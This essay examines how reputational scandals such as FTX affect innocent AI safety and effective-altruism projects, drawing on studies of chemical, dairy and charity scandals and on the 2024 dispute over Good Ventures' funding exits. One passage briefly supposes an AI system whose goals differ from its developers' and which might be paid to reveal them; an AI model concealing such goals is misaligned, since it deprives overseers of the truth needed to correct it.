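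The growth in MATS is better evidence, since thousands of people wouldn't apply to a field they considered disgraced. But many of the new applicants may never have connected the field with EA. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes AI safety as becoming a separate movement with its own routes for newcomers, many of whom join because they care about AI and not because of EA. A programme can gain many such applicants and still lose the few experienced researchers it most wanted. For senior hires, the reasons people give for declining offers would be more informative than the number of applications.

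EA Global, the movement's main conference series, had more attendees in London in 2023 than in 2022. Its San Francisco Bay Area conference had fewer, but it took place at a different time of year and in a different venue, with less money for travel. The organisers also select who may attend, so attendance partly reflects how many people they can admit. The number of applications would be a better measure, and Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had heard by April 2023 that it seemed unaffected.

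eNCA's report from November 2026 describes several difficult years after FTX before the recovery that Zachary Robinson sees in October's attendance in New York. It gives no attendance figure, and even a record crowd would leave open whether it came because EA had regained its good name or because AI was in the news every day.

### FTX and ChatGPT in the same month

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Comparing projects before and after the bankruptcy therefore measures the combined effect of both events, a problem statisticians call confounding. Very few programmes would have opened and closed a round of applications in the 19 days between them, so application data would rarely separate the two effects.

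Suppose an AI safety course received 1,000 applications in 2022. Interest in AI would have doubled that to 2,000 in 2023, but the FTX scandal deterred a fifth of the people who would have applied, so the course received 1,600. The course lost 400 applicants to the scandal, but its managers would report 60% growth and might reasonably conclude that FTX had done no harm.

Evaluators need to compare a project that shrank after losing an FTX grant with a similar project that lost no funding to separate reputational harm from the effect of the missing money.

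Measures that stopped growing are hard to interpret. The EA Forum's traffic in August 2023 was about the same as a year earlier, which some people took as a return to normal. But much of the forum is about AI, which became a subject of general conversation in 2023. One commenter compared the forum to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by 35%. The comparison is fair, although nobody knows how much the forum would have grown without the scandal.

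The effects of later scandals are also hard to separate from those of other events. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman about two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, so any change in EA's reputation that winter could have come from either event. The administration's 2026 political campaign to discredit AI safety followed calls by the heads of AI companies for slower development, and those calls probably increased interest in AI safety at the same time.

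### A comparison that could separate them

The best available approach is probably difference in differences, which here means comparing growth in applications to AI safety programmes that carried the EA label with growth at similar programmes that did not. ChatGPT should have increased interest in both groups. If the FTX scandal did damage through the EA label, applications to the EA-branded programmes should have grown more slowly than applications to the others.

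For example, suppose applications to the unbranded programmes rose from 400 to 800, while applications to the branded ones rose from 1,000 to 1,500. If applications to the branded programmes had also doubled, they would have reached 2,000. The estimated effect of the label is therefore a loss of 500 applications, or 25%.

The estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the scandal. An analyst can partly check this by comparing their growth over several application rounds before November 2022. If the groups were already growing at different rates, the comparison is unreliable.

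ChatGPT's release could also make the assumption false. Someone who first became interested in AI in 2023 would be more likely to find an unbranded course through a search engine than an EA-branded one through a student group, so the unbranded courses would grow faster even if nobody thought less of EA because of FTX. The analyst could count only applicants who had heard of AI safety before November 2022. The analyst could also compare EA-branded and unbranded programmes about global health, where ChatGPT should have made little difference.

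Applicants who avoid an EA-branded course and apply to an unbranded one cause a different error. Each counts twice, as a loss to one group and as growth in the other, so the estimate of harm comes out too high. A funder of the whole field may not mind such switches. If the scandal instead put people off AI safety in general, both groups would lose applicants and the estimate would be too low.

The analyst would need the following from each programme:

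- the number of applications in every round from about 2021 to 2024, with opening and closing dates
- offers made and declined, with reasons where people gave them
- how it described itself in October 2022 (many programmes may have dropped the EA label later, so today's website is a poor guide)
- its spending on outreach, its number of places and the stipend it offered
- any money it received or expected from FTX
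- where applicants had first heard of it, and how much experience they had

Coefficient Giving funds enough of these programmes that it could ask most of them for the same figures. This would cost little compared with its grants, but it could detect only a large effect. Suppose each group has eight programmes, and growth varies between similar programmes with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale, so that a programme one standard deviation above average has a growth factor about 1.65 times the average. The standard error of the comparison is then 0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 0.25. A loss of applicants would have to reach roughly 40% to stand out clearly from chance.

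An experiment could detect smaller effects and reach people the surveys missed. A researcher could show several hundred machine-learning researchers or congressional staff the same description of a fellowship, name an EA-linked funder in half the copies, and ask whether they would apply or host a fellow. This would measure the label's current effect from all causes, not the effect FTX had in 2022, but the current effect is more useful to someone deciding on a new grant. People may respond differently to a real offer, but a large difference between the two groups would still be good evidence that the label deters people.

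### The evidence for each channel

The table lists a verdict for each way a scandal can affect other organisations. It separates groups that are openly part of EA from AI safety projects, because most of the evidence is about the EA groups. Where the verdict is "unmeasured", harm may well have occurred.

| Channel | EA groups | AI safety projects |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Harm shown, size uncertain | A few likely cases, overall effect unmeasured |
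| Recruitment | Harm likely | No visible fall in numbers, effect on quality unmeasured |
| Event hosts and partners | Reported but not counted | Unmeasured |
| Access to officials | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Staff morale | Harm shown | Probably milder, not measured separately |
| Regulators | No clear case of spillover | No clear case of spillover |

The conclusion about donors rests partly on accounts that West gathered from people raising money for projects within Effective Ventures. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding EA movement-building because of FTX. A few others gave more to make up for the missing money, and most had hardly changed. West's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered, while fundraising for community-building had suffered mildly to moderately, not counting the loss of FTX's own grants. These accounts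 are anecdotal and probably underrepresent donors who stopped talking to fundraisers.

Lightcone's loss of Open Philanthropy's support is the most important likely case of scandal harming an AI safety project. If Lightcone is right that reputation was the reason, the donor that mattered most already knew the field well, and no survey of public opinion would have predicted the loss.

In the December 2022 survey, 13% of respondents agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected long-term harm. The most engaged members, who are also the most likely to work at funded projects, were more likely to report such harm. Even so, at the average rate, a project with 20 staff would have had two or three people in real difficulty that winter, which a decent manager could probably handle.

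Evidence about partners is mostly private. One contributor to the EA Forum was almost certain that EA had lost credibility with important people, and reported that friendly organisations had explicitly refused to be publicly associated with EA because of its branding. The contributor accepted the survey results but worried that they made others take the problem less seriously. That worry seems justified, because a partner who quietly declines to co-sign a report doesn't affect the results of a poll of 5,600 Americans.

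The largest gap in the evidence concerns officials, on whom much AI policy work depends. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and found this plausible, but guessed that EAs in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. No data supports either view. The Horizon Institute's placement figures can't settle the question because they leave out the offices that refused. Fellowship programmes could start to fill this gap by recording every office that declines a fellow or stops replying, along with any reason it gives.

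## What research on other scandals shows about innocent organisations

Nobody has measured most of the effects of scandals on AI safety projects, so funders have to base their starting estimates on research from other fields. Research on companies and charities has found two opposite effects. Contagion is when an innocent organisation loses support because it resembles the guilty one. Substitution is when people move their support from the guilty organisation to an innocent rival. The best studies of companies mostly show contagion, while the best evidence on charities points to substitution.

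Both effects can happen at once. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the “Foundational” Grand Challenge* describes how, after the sex scandals in the Catholic Church, some members gave up religion altogether and others joined more extreme congregations. The two effects can also offset each other. Suppose 60 donors leave a disgraced charity for a similar one that already has 1,000. If the scandal drives away 50 of those 1,000, the second charity gains ten donors overall. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the scandal had hardly affected the second charity.

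### Contagion between companies

The most detailed figures come from the American chemical industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They identified 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, and compared each company's share price over the next five days with the price they would have expected without the accident. If investors think an accident will bring stricter regulation or lower demand for the whole industry, the shares of innocent companies should fall too.

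After an accident, shares in innocent companies in the same line of business also fell, but only by between a tenth and a quarter as much as shares in the company responsible. When nobody died, the responsible company's share price fell by about 1.4% on average, and the other companies' by about 0.15%. When an employee died, the falls were about 4% and 1%.

The losses also depended on earlier events. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of their sample but compared accidents before and after it. An average accident cost innocent companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five years after. The loss became negligible after the industry introduced Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, at the end of 1989.

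If the same holds for charities, a major scandal makes later, smaller ones more damaging to related organisations. That would fit how quickly commentators compared the OpenAI dismissal to FTX.

These estimates are less certain than the sample of 30,751 share-price changes suggests, because the changes all come from the same 92 accidents and the shares of similar companies tend to move together. Only about 4% of the changes date from before Bhopal. Something other than Responsible Care may also have calmed investors in the 1990s, although Barnett and King tested whether the memory of Bhopal was fading and found no significant sign of it.

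Contagion also occurs in other industries. Barnett and King cite earlier research on product recalls, which found that one drug company's recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling company, even though it might have hoped to win some of its rival's customers.

A scandal can harm organisations that did nothing wrong. In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022) used company records and official inspection reports to study Chinese dairy exporters after a contamination scandal in 2008. Companies whose products were not contaminated still suffered sizable losses, because foreign buyers judged them partly by their country. An innocent grantee may also suffer if outsiders judge it by its association with EA without checking its accounts.

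### How long the harm lasts

The five-day period in the chemical study is weak evidence of how long the harm lasted. A share price reflects all the future profits investors expect, so it can fall in a day because of harm they expect to last for years.

Greve's *The Skandia Scandal* describes a 2009 study, conducted with Jonsson and Fujiwara-Greve, of a scandal at the Swedish financial company Skandia. The study examined how the scandal spread to innocent organisations, and when customers left Skandia and came back. Each mention of the scandal led customers to withdraw money from Skandia, which took three years to recover. Innocent organisations probably recover sooner than the guilty one, so three years is a reasonable upper estimate of how long most of them take. It may be too short when new scandals keep reviving the old one, as with EA.

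Early counts can also be too low. In February 2018 the press reported that Oxfam staff had used prostitutes during a relief mission in Haiti. *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation* (2018), written that month, counted about 7,000 British donors who had cancelled gifts worth 3.5% of Oxfam's income in the UK. By July, Oxfam had lost as many regular givers in the six months since the scandal broke as it normally loses in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Oxfam's director of fundraising admitted that in March the charity had "wrongly assumed" that everyone who was going to react had done so. A funder who asks grantees about lost donors a month after a scandal should ask again later in the year.

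### Substitution between charities

Oxfam's losses came directly from its own scandal. *Spillovers in the Charitable Market* (Xu, 2022) examines how such scandals affect other charities. Xu searched media coverage for large shocks to a charity's reputation and compared the wording of charities' missions to find the ones most like it. Donations to those similar charities rose after a negative shock. The later version, in *Essays on the Economics of Prosocial Behaviour* (Xu, 2025), found the same effect only among charities with closely aligned missions, and not when charities were grouped by the usual, much broader sector categories.

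This makes sense if donors care mainly about the work. A donor who funds clean water still wants people to have it after a scandal at one charity, and another water charity is the obvious place to send the money.

Xu suggests that bad publicity for one charity does no harm to others. That conclusion is too broad for groups that share a movement but do different work. A malaria charity and an AI research group may both have EA founders, but their missions have few words in common, so Xu's method would not pair them. It could miss harm that spreads through a shared label, donor or trustee, the connections that matter most in AI safety.

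Surveys of trust also find little contagion among charities in general. *No Global Crisis of Trust* examined public trust in nonprofits across 31 countries from 2011 to 2019. Trust rose slightly over the period, and scandals at individual charities had not damaged trust in the sector, according to Pro Bono News' *Why the idea of a trust crisis in NFPs is ‘not grounded’*. Devpolicy found that average trust in aid organisations in Australia hardly changed after the Oxfam scandal. Because people might not think of Oxfam when asked about aid organisations, its researchers also asked a version of the question that named Oxfam as an example. The answers were not significantly different.

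The evidence from Britain, where Oxfam is based, is less comforting. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reports findings by the Charities Aid Foundation that both trust and giving had fallen. By then the charity Kids Company had collapsed, and there had been a controversy over fundraising methods and revelations about abuse in the aid sector. Several scandals in a few years may do damage that a single one would not, much as accidents became more costly to innocent companies after Bhopal. But the fall in total giving includes money lost by the guilty charities, so it doesn't measure how much the innocent ones lost.

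None of these surveys closely matches EA's situation. Oxfam is one of many thousands of charities, and most people who trust "charities" have several others in mind. EA is small, and FTX was a much larger part of what outsiders knew about it.

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, is a starting point for the wider literature.

### What makes contagion or substitution more likely

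Similarity to the organisation in the scandal can predict either harm or benefit, so it is a poor guide by itself. In the chemical study, companies with a plant in the same narrow line of business as the accident did between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points worse than other chemical companies. Among charities, the most similar ones gained. The difference probably depends on whether observers suspect the other organisations of the same fault, as *Goofus or Gallant?* proposes. An explosion at a chemical plant is a reason to worry about other plants that use the same process and so share the hazard, whereas theft at a charity is little reason to suspect another charity with the same mission.

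If an AI safety course loses its money to a dishonest treasurer, a donor can safely switch to another course. But if the money was lost because the board consisted of the founder's friends, the donor may reasonably avoid any course with a board like that.

*A shared name or label* matters most when outsiders can't tell the members of a group apart. Economists say such a group has a collective reputation. Barnett and King quote the economist Jean Tirole's warning that new members can suffer from the "original sin of their elders" long after the elders have gone. An AI safety group founded in 2025 could suffer in this way because of FTX. The dairy scandal is the clearest evidence, because the exporters shared a country with the guilty companies but had no say in how they behaved.

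There is much less evidence that *shared governance* spreads the damage from a scandal, and the argument rests mainly on common sense. If a trustee sits on the boards of two organisations and one has a scandal, outsiders have a reason to ask what the other board knew. The Charity Commission examined Effective Ventures' links with the FTX Foundation, among other things. A shared trustee is also more serious than a shared label because the suspicion may be correct.

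*Visible separation* should reduce contagion, but joining a voluntary code may not be enough. Members of one such code, Responsible Care, suffered as much from other companies' accidents as non-members did. However, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think better information was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials before anything went wrong and helped one another respond to accidents.

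Critics pointed out that nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the rules, and other research found that members did not cut their pollution faster than non-members. A code sets good organisations apart only if joining is too burdensome for bad ones and somebody independent verifies compliance. A funder who wants to protect one grantee should therefore put more weight on an outside audit than on a signed pledge. A funder with fifty grantees has more reason to promote a common code, since the funder would gain from whatever protection each member gave the others.

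*News coverage* makes the direct damage worse, and probably the spillover too. *Spreading the News* studied American nonprofits that had disclosed a theft or other diversion of their assets. Donations fell afterwards, and fell further when the press reported the loss. Donors were more forgiving if the organisation recovered more of the money and improved its governance.

### How far this applies to AI safety projects

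The studies of charities describe the behaviour of thousands of small donors, many of whom do nothing when a scandal breaks. *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation* attributes much of Oxfam's resilience to this. A regular gift continues until the donor cancels it, so even a disgusted donor may keep paying. A foundation grant, by contrast, ends on a fixed date, and someone at the foundation has to argue for a new one. A funder who is only slightly uneasy about a project can drop it by doing nothing, so Oxfam's low cancellation figures understate the risk to a project that depends on one or two grants.

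Large funders know more than the public, which should limit contagion, because much of it happens when people cannot tell organisations apart. They also check more carefully. Private Banker International's *Oxfam sex scandal may impact HNW philanthropy* said that checks take longer for larger gifts, and predicted that the scandal would make private banks examine charities more closely. Careful checks can clear an innocent project, but a small project may run short of money while it waits.

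However, expertise doesn't guarantee fair judgement. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover any business that involved chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. One broker, quoted by Barnett and King, said the disaster had given insurers "an excuse to say no". A foundation may also know that a project is innocent and still drop it to protect its own reputation. Lightcone believes this is why it lost Good Ventures' support. Studies of small donors can't capture this motive, because newspapers don't cover the donations of an ordinary Oxfam supporter who gives £10 a month.

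Substitution is also less likely when the scandal is at a funder. Donors to a disgraced charity still have their money and can give it to another organisation. When FTX failed, the money itself disappeared, so there were no donors looking for other AI safety projects to fund. By contrast, if Coefficient Giving stopped funding a training programme because of misconduct there, it would still want to train researchers and might well give the money to a similar programme with a good record.

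Staff may be less likely than donors to withdraw their support after a scandal. ERNOP (2026), a network of philanthropy researchers, summarises a study of how volunteers respond to unethical conduct at nonprofits. The moral seriousness of the misconduct affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their willingness to volunteer. This is consistent with the small share of people in EA who stopped working on EA projects after FTX, although paid employees, unlike volunteers, have salaries to consider.

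For a moderate scandal at a similar organisation, a usable first guess is that an innocent organisation will lose a tenth to a quarter of what the guilty party loses, the ratio found in the chemical industry. The ratio does not hold when the guilty party collapses. FTX lost everything, but nothing suggests that the typical EA charity lost a quarter of its support through reputation alone. The ratio is also an average over many companies whose results varied enormously, whereas a project with one main funder usually either keeps its grant or loses it. For such a project, asking the funder what would make it withdraw is more useful than any figure from the chemical or dairy industries.

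## Deciding whether reputational cost should count in a grant decision

A funder that expects bad publicity about one project to hurt its other grantees has to decide whether to count that harm against the project. The best documented case is from June 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in a public exchange on the EA Forum, mostly with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure. Harm to other grantees is real and should count. But much of what people called reputational caution in this case was Moskovitz's reluctance to answer for work he did not believe in, which needs a different justification. The caution also seems to have spread to projects that nobody had decided to exclude.

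### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures did not fully exit any focus area, and the work it dropped made up less than 10% of any one area. It also decided not to enter new causes for the time being. Good Ventures had funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, so cuts of less than 5% would have come to under $29 million a year. It acknowledged that it was very likely leaving "significant opportunities for impact on the table".

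Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a full list. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on digital minds as one example of a new area staff had wanted to explore. This field covers whether AI systems could have experiences or deserve moral consideration. The rest of the list comes from grantees, staff and forum users. One user also mentioned gene editing but was not sure which kind.

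| Area | Who disclosed it | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, in June 2024 | Open again |
| Welfare of insects, shrimp and wild animals | Grantees and forum users | No reopening announced |
| Rationality community building | Lightcone and its former grant officer | No reopening announced |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in late 2024 | Open to more of it, case by case |
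| Macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects | Open Philanthropy, in October 2025 | Open case by case |

It is unclear whether the limit on right-of-centre work was part of the June decision or a separate one. The budget for farm animal welfare stayed the same, so the money withdrawn from shrimp and insects went to other farm animals.

Some grantees lost a great deal of funding. According to one answer to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

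### Moskovitz's reasons

The official reason was limited time, because each new cause took up the attention of Good Ventures' leaders and expansion had "stretched us too thin". Forum users asked why digital minds should need more attention than technical AI safety, which received far more money. Habryka guessed that limited capacity was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not value the work and had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that caused them problems.

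Moskovitz replied that the second part was "basically right", though he believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He added that the costs fell on the EA movement as well as on the couple. Work on digital minds, for example, might make people think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, even though AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

Many readers took this as an admission that public relations had driven the decision, and Moskovitz objected. He explained that he had agreed with Habryka because the guess covered more than reputation. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with Habryka by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, collected his objections. Moskovitz called PR risk "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources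 scarcer than money.

For example, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and remained unconvinced. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and each one took thought. By contrast, his national political work in 2024 made him anxious about retribution, but he continued because he believed in it. He said the cuts fell "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential".

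That account is believable, but reputation is still part of the decision. As another commenter under the podcast pointed out, a bad reputation uses up attention and political influence, among other things. Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because he found that each detail gave people in EA more to fight over, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered in each area.

### Why harm to other grantees should count

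When a project embarrasses the field, the harm to organisations other than the project and its funder is called the reputational externality. The project's staff have little reason to avoid this harm, since they get the benefit of their work while other groups lose host offices or donors. A funder with hundreds of grantees is often the only party that can weigh the benefit against the harm. If it ignores the harm, it is in effect sacrificing some grantees' opportunities to support another's work, without asking them.

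Evidence from chemical companies and dairy exporters shows that such harm can be real even when the other organisations are innocent. One forum contributor thought it had also happened in EA, and that one of the big harms from FTX was how quickly its money had reached projects that looked bad and, in the contributor's opinion, were bad. Another contributor had found that even highly educated friends outside EA thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. This person suggested that a hostile writer could easily contrast millions spent on robot minds that don't exist yet with the suffering of real people.

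A funder that counts the embarrassing articles a project causes should also count the donors and researchers it attracts, even though these gains are hard to establish. Otherwise, the funder will reject too many unusual proposals. Habryka argued that unusual projects had drawn in major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would otherwise have stayed away, and thought a different approach might have created a much larger coalition. Neither had data, and Moskovitz said he saw no good way to settle the question.

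### Habryka's case against funding by reputation

Habryka was mainly concerned about the effect on research. People working on a complicated subject like AI risk have to be able to follow an argument to its conclusion, and over a career this almost always leads them to a conclusion that hurts their social standing. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe was itself eccentric when LessWrong began discussing it. If the largest funder drops work because of how it looks, researchers learn which conclusions to avoid.

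Animal welfare offers some support for this. One forum contributor argued that promising work such as stunning shrimp before slaughter could attract funding only because EA was willing to explore strange ideas. They added that research on wild animals had started as a reputational risk but now looked like ordinary science to most outsiders. On this view, a funder that had rejected strange projects ten years earlier would have missed a lasting benefit to avoid temporary embarrassment.

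Excluding digital minds may also have directly harmed AI safety. Some participants in the exchange wanted to study whether people could make deals with AI systems, for instance by paying an AI to reveal that its goals differ from its developers' goals. That requires some idea of what, if anything, an AI system wants. Others were sceptical, partly because an AI would have good reason to suspect a trick.

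Habryka also warned Moskovitz that he was "showing vulnerability to reputational threats", though Habryka was less confident about this than about the rest of his argument. If criticising a funder reliably gets a grantee defunded, anyone who dislikes the grantee has a reason to criticise the funder. This is a good argument for ignoring critics who want to cut off the money, but it has little bearing on a partner who quietly stops replying to emails, because that partner isn't trying to influence the funder.

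Another worry was that the policy would drive away the people who had built the field. Later in 2024 Habryka estimated that hardly any of them, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important. Habryka described this as partly speculation. The list of those who could not get funding also included, as an uncertain guess, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant. According to Habryka, two other organisations in the discussion, ARC and METR, had mostly avoided the money because of conflicts of interest, which is a different reason from being unwelcome.

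Habryka's most convincing point is that a funder leaving a sub-cause would normally still pay for an organisation's work in other areas. Good Ventures still funded AI safety, but it would not fund Lightcone at all, even though Lightcone runs a forum for AI safety researchers. Habryka called this a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" and asked that Lightcone be judged on its effect on AI risk.

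Moskovitz largely accepted the description. He said he had first tried to be selective, but could not predict from his initial impressions which grants he would later regret, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. With broad exclusions, he did not have to examine each case, but he was certain to refuse some projects that posed no problem, much as outsiders blame innocent groups for sharing a label with a guilty one.

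### A donor's right to decline

Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). This position doesn't depend on any estimate of reputational harm.

Funders have a strong moral basis for refusing to pay for something they find wrong. People who pay for a platform bear some responsibility for what happens on it, and few would think that a good overall result obliges them to keep paying. Moskovitz said he did not want to wake up to find that somebody he loathed had been given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". No grantee has a claim on his money, and he never promised to spend it only according to expected value.

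Some observers thought that this moral objection was the main one. A commenter under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* believed that it concerned the racist views of some people the rationality community attracts, and had little to do with right-wing politics in general. Another forum user suggested that people often talk about reputation because it is easier to say that something will put others off than to start a long argument about racism. If so, when a funder gives reputation as its reason, the grantee will reply with evidence about publicity, which can't change the funder's mind because the real objection is moral.

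Habryka answered that any platform for open discussion will host people its creators find despicable, and that LessWrong's job was to let readers judge for themselves. He also thought Moskovitz could fund good work without defending every grant, since the public lets billionaires buy yachts without demanding an explanation. But critics have more reason to ask what a billionaire is trying to promote when the money funds a project that publishes writing or invites speakers than when it buys a yacht.

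A funder can separate a moral objection from concern about other grantees by asking whether it would mind if somebody else paid. If a project threatens the rest of the field, changing its funder doesn't remove the threat. Moskovitz said he was "explicitly pro-funding by others" and hoped another donor would take over the work on digital minds. That suggests he was concerned mainly with his own responsibility and limited attention, and less with a danger to AI safety as a whole.

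The right to decline is harder to exercise fairly when one donor supplies most of a field's money, because that donor's personal preference can decide whether a line of research exists. Jason, a forum contributor, did not think this obliged Good Ventures to keep funding the work, but thought it created a duty to be open. Someone choosing between working in a neglected area and earning money to donate to it needs to know that the main funder has left. Jason also compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American law requires longer notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once.

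Open Philanthropy also had a duty to be clear, because many people treated its grants as a ranking of what does the most good. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that it was "clearly less true than in the past" that how it divided money between causes reflected its leaders' "unconstrained recommendations". The absence of a grant is therefore weaker evidence than it once was of what the staff think of a project.

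### Whether bad publicity fell on the areas that were cut

In the 2024 exchange, one contributor did a quick search for negative coverage of EA and Open Philanthropy and found that it was overwhelmingly about AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy. The possible exception was the Wytham Abbey conference venue. The main investigations and attacks since 2023 fit this pattern. Politico wrote about Horizon, RAND and CSET, and the 2026 political campaign was mainly about AI regulation.

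Critics have also emphasized Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic, which no change in sub-causes could affect. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz has since distanced himself somewhat from the company.

Moskovitz never expected the cuts to end the criticism. He said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, in which doing fewer things attracts fewer attacks. Habryka replied that doing fewer things would also attract less support. The dropped areas were small and obscure in 2024, so the lack of coverage may only mean that no hostile journalist had found them yet.

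Moskovitz was right that work on invertebrates could become a target, as the "shrimp over families" line in the 2026 White House memo showed. But Good Ventures had left that area more than two years earlier, and the memo's author still used shrimp against the whole movement. The exit may have spared Good Ventures a more specific accusation, but it seems to have done little to protect its grantees.

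Good Ventures stopped funding work on insects but kept funding AI policy, which would have been the obvious thing to cut if its main goal had been to avoid bad publicity. This fits Moskovitz's explanation that he would accept trouble for work he strongly believed in.

### Whether more funders reduce the harm or only move it

Moskovitz hoped that a larger group of funders would share both the financial and the other burdens of unusual work. Adding funders can reduce the burden on each donor without reducing the harm to other grantees. Suppose ten donors each pay a tenth of the budget of a project that a newspaper then ridicules. Each donor has fewer angry messages to answer and takes a smaller share of the blame. But if a university reacts by avoiding everything linked to EA, the other grantees lose just as much as they would have with a single donor.

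The harm to them could even grow. One contributor to the exchange pointed out that a single careful funder can refuse to support projects that would embarrass everyone, and that new funders might be less careful. The contributor still favoured more funders, but did not expect the movement to get both more funders and better publicity. FTX is the obvious example. Moskovitz had welcomed it as a sign that he would no longer be the only large donor, but after it collapsed he found that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'".

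Giving through an intermediary doesn't remove the blame from a funder. A forum user suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he hadn't voted for Boudin. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported Boudin in later years. Explaining this in a public statement had helped only a little. Habryka agreed that critics would still blame Good Ventures for an endowed organisation's grants, and thought that using layers of organisations to hide an association damages trust. He still favoured an endowment because it would let other people make more of the decisions.

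Other funders did step in to support research on digital minds. In May 2025, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced research fellowships and project grants from Longview Philanthropy, working with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* invited further applications in 2026. The research continued, and the reputational risk of funding it passed from Good Ventures to the new funders. But any harm to AI safety's reputation would have remained. Longview also has well-known ties to EA, so anyone who thought less of the field because of digital minds would have had the same reason as before.

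Having more funders is still worthwhile because it makes the field less dependent on one donor's judgement. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger. The amount from these donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving.

### The second, hidden discount

In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka argues that because Open Philanthropy needed Good Ventures' approval, projects had to meet a stricter standard than Good Ventures' own. A project had to be good, and its reputational risk had to be not just low but obviously low, because staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Asking about a doubtful case would have used up the attention that Good Ventures was trying to save, so it was easier not to ask.

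Caution can compound as it passes from donors to grantmakers to applicants. Suppose a donor wants risky projects to be 25% better than safe ones. If a grantmaker who is unsure of the donor's tastes adds another 25% as a precaution, a risky project has to be about 56% better. Applicants may then guess at the grantmaker's tastes and drop their more unusual plans before applying. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, and the dropped plans never appear among the rejected applications.

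The interviewers acknowledge that the podcast is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response. But its public statements support part of Habryka's account. When Berger announced the exit, he wrote that Open Philanthropy would have a higher bar for recommending grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would report a huge change and say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but considered "huge" a judgement call.

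Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, gave a more reassuring account in late 2024. He wrote that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy had refused particular projects were wrong, and that many grantees openly disagreed with the organization. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and that he lacked good proposals despite years of searching.

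Both accounts could be true. People who believe the main funder is closed to conservatives are less likely to start a conservative AI policy group, so the funder sees few good proposals. Habryka had told readers that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything even slightly right of centre, but Muehlhauser said this was far from the real limits. Anyone who believed Habryka's version may have given up unnecessarily. Vague limits protected Moskovitz from arguments over details, but they probably made the chilling effect worse because applicants had to guess what the limits were.

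Based on what Habryka had heard from staff, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. A funder with the same problem could ask its grantmakers to record each project they liked but did not put forward, and why. If the donor would have approved many of these projects, staff have been applying a reputational discount that nobody asked for. The donor could also set the discount personally and tell staff to leave it out of their ratings, so that it counts only once.

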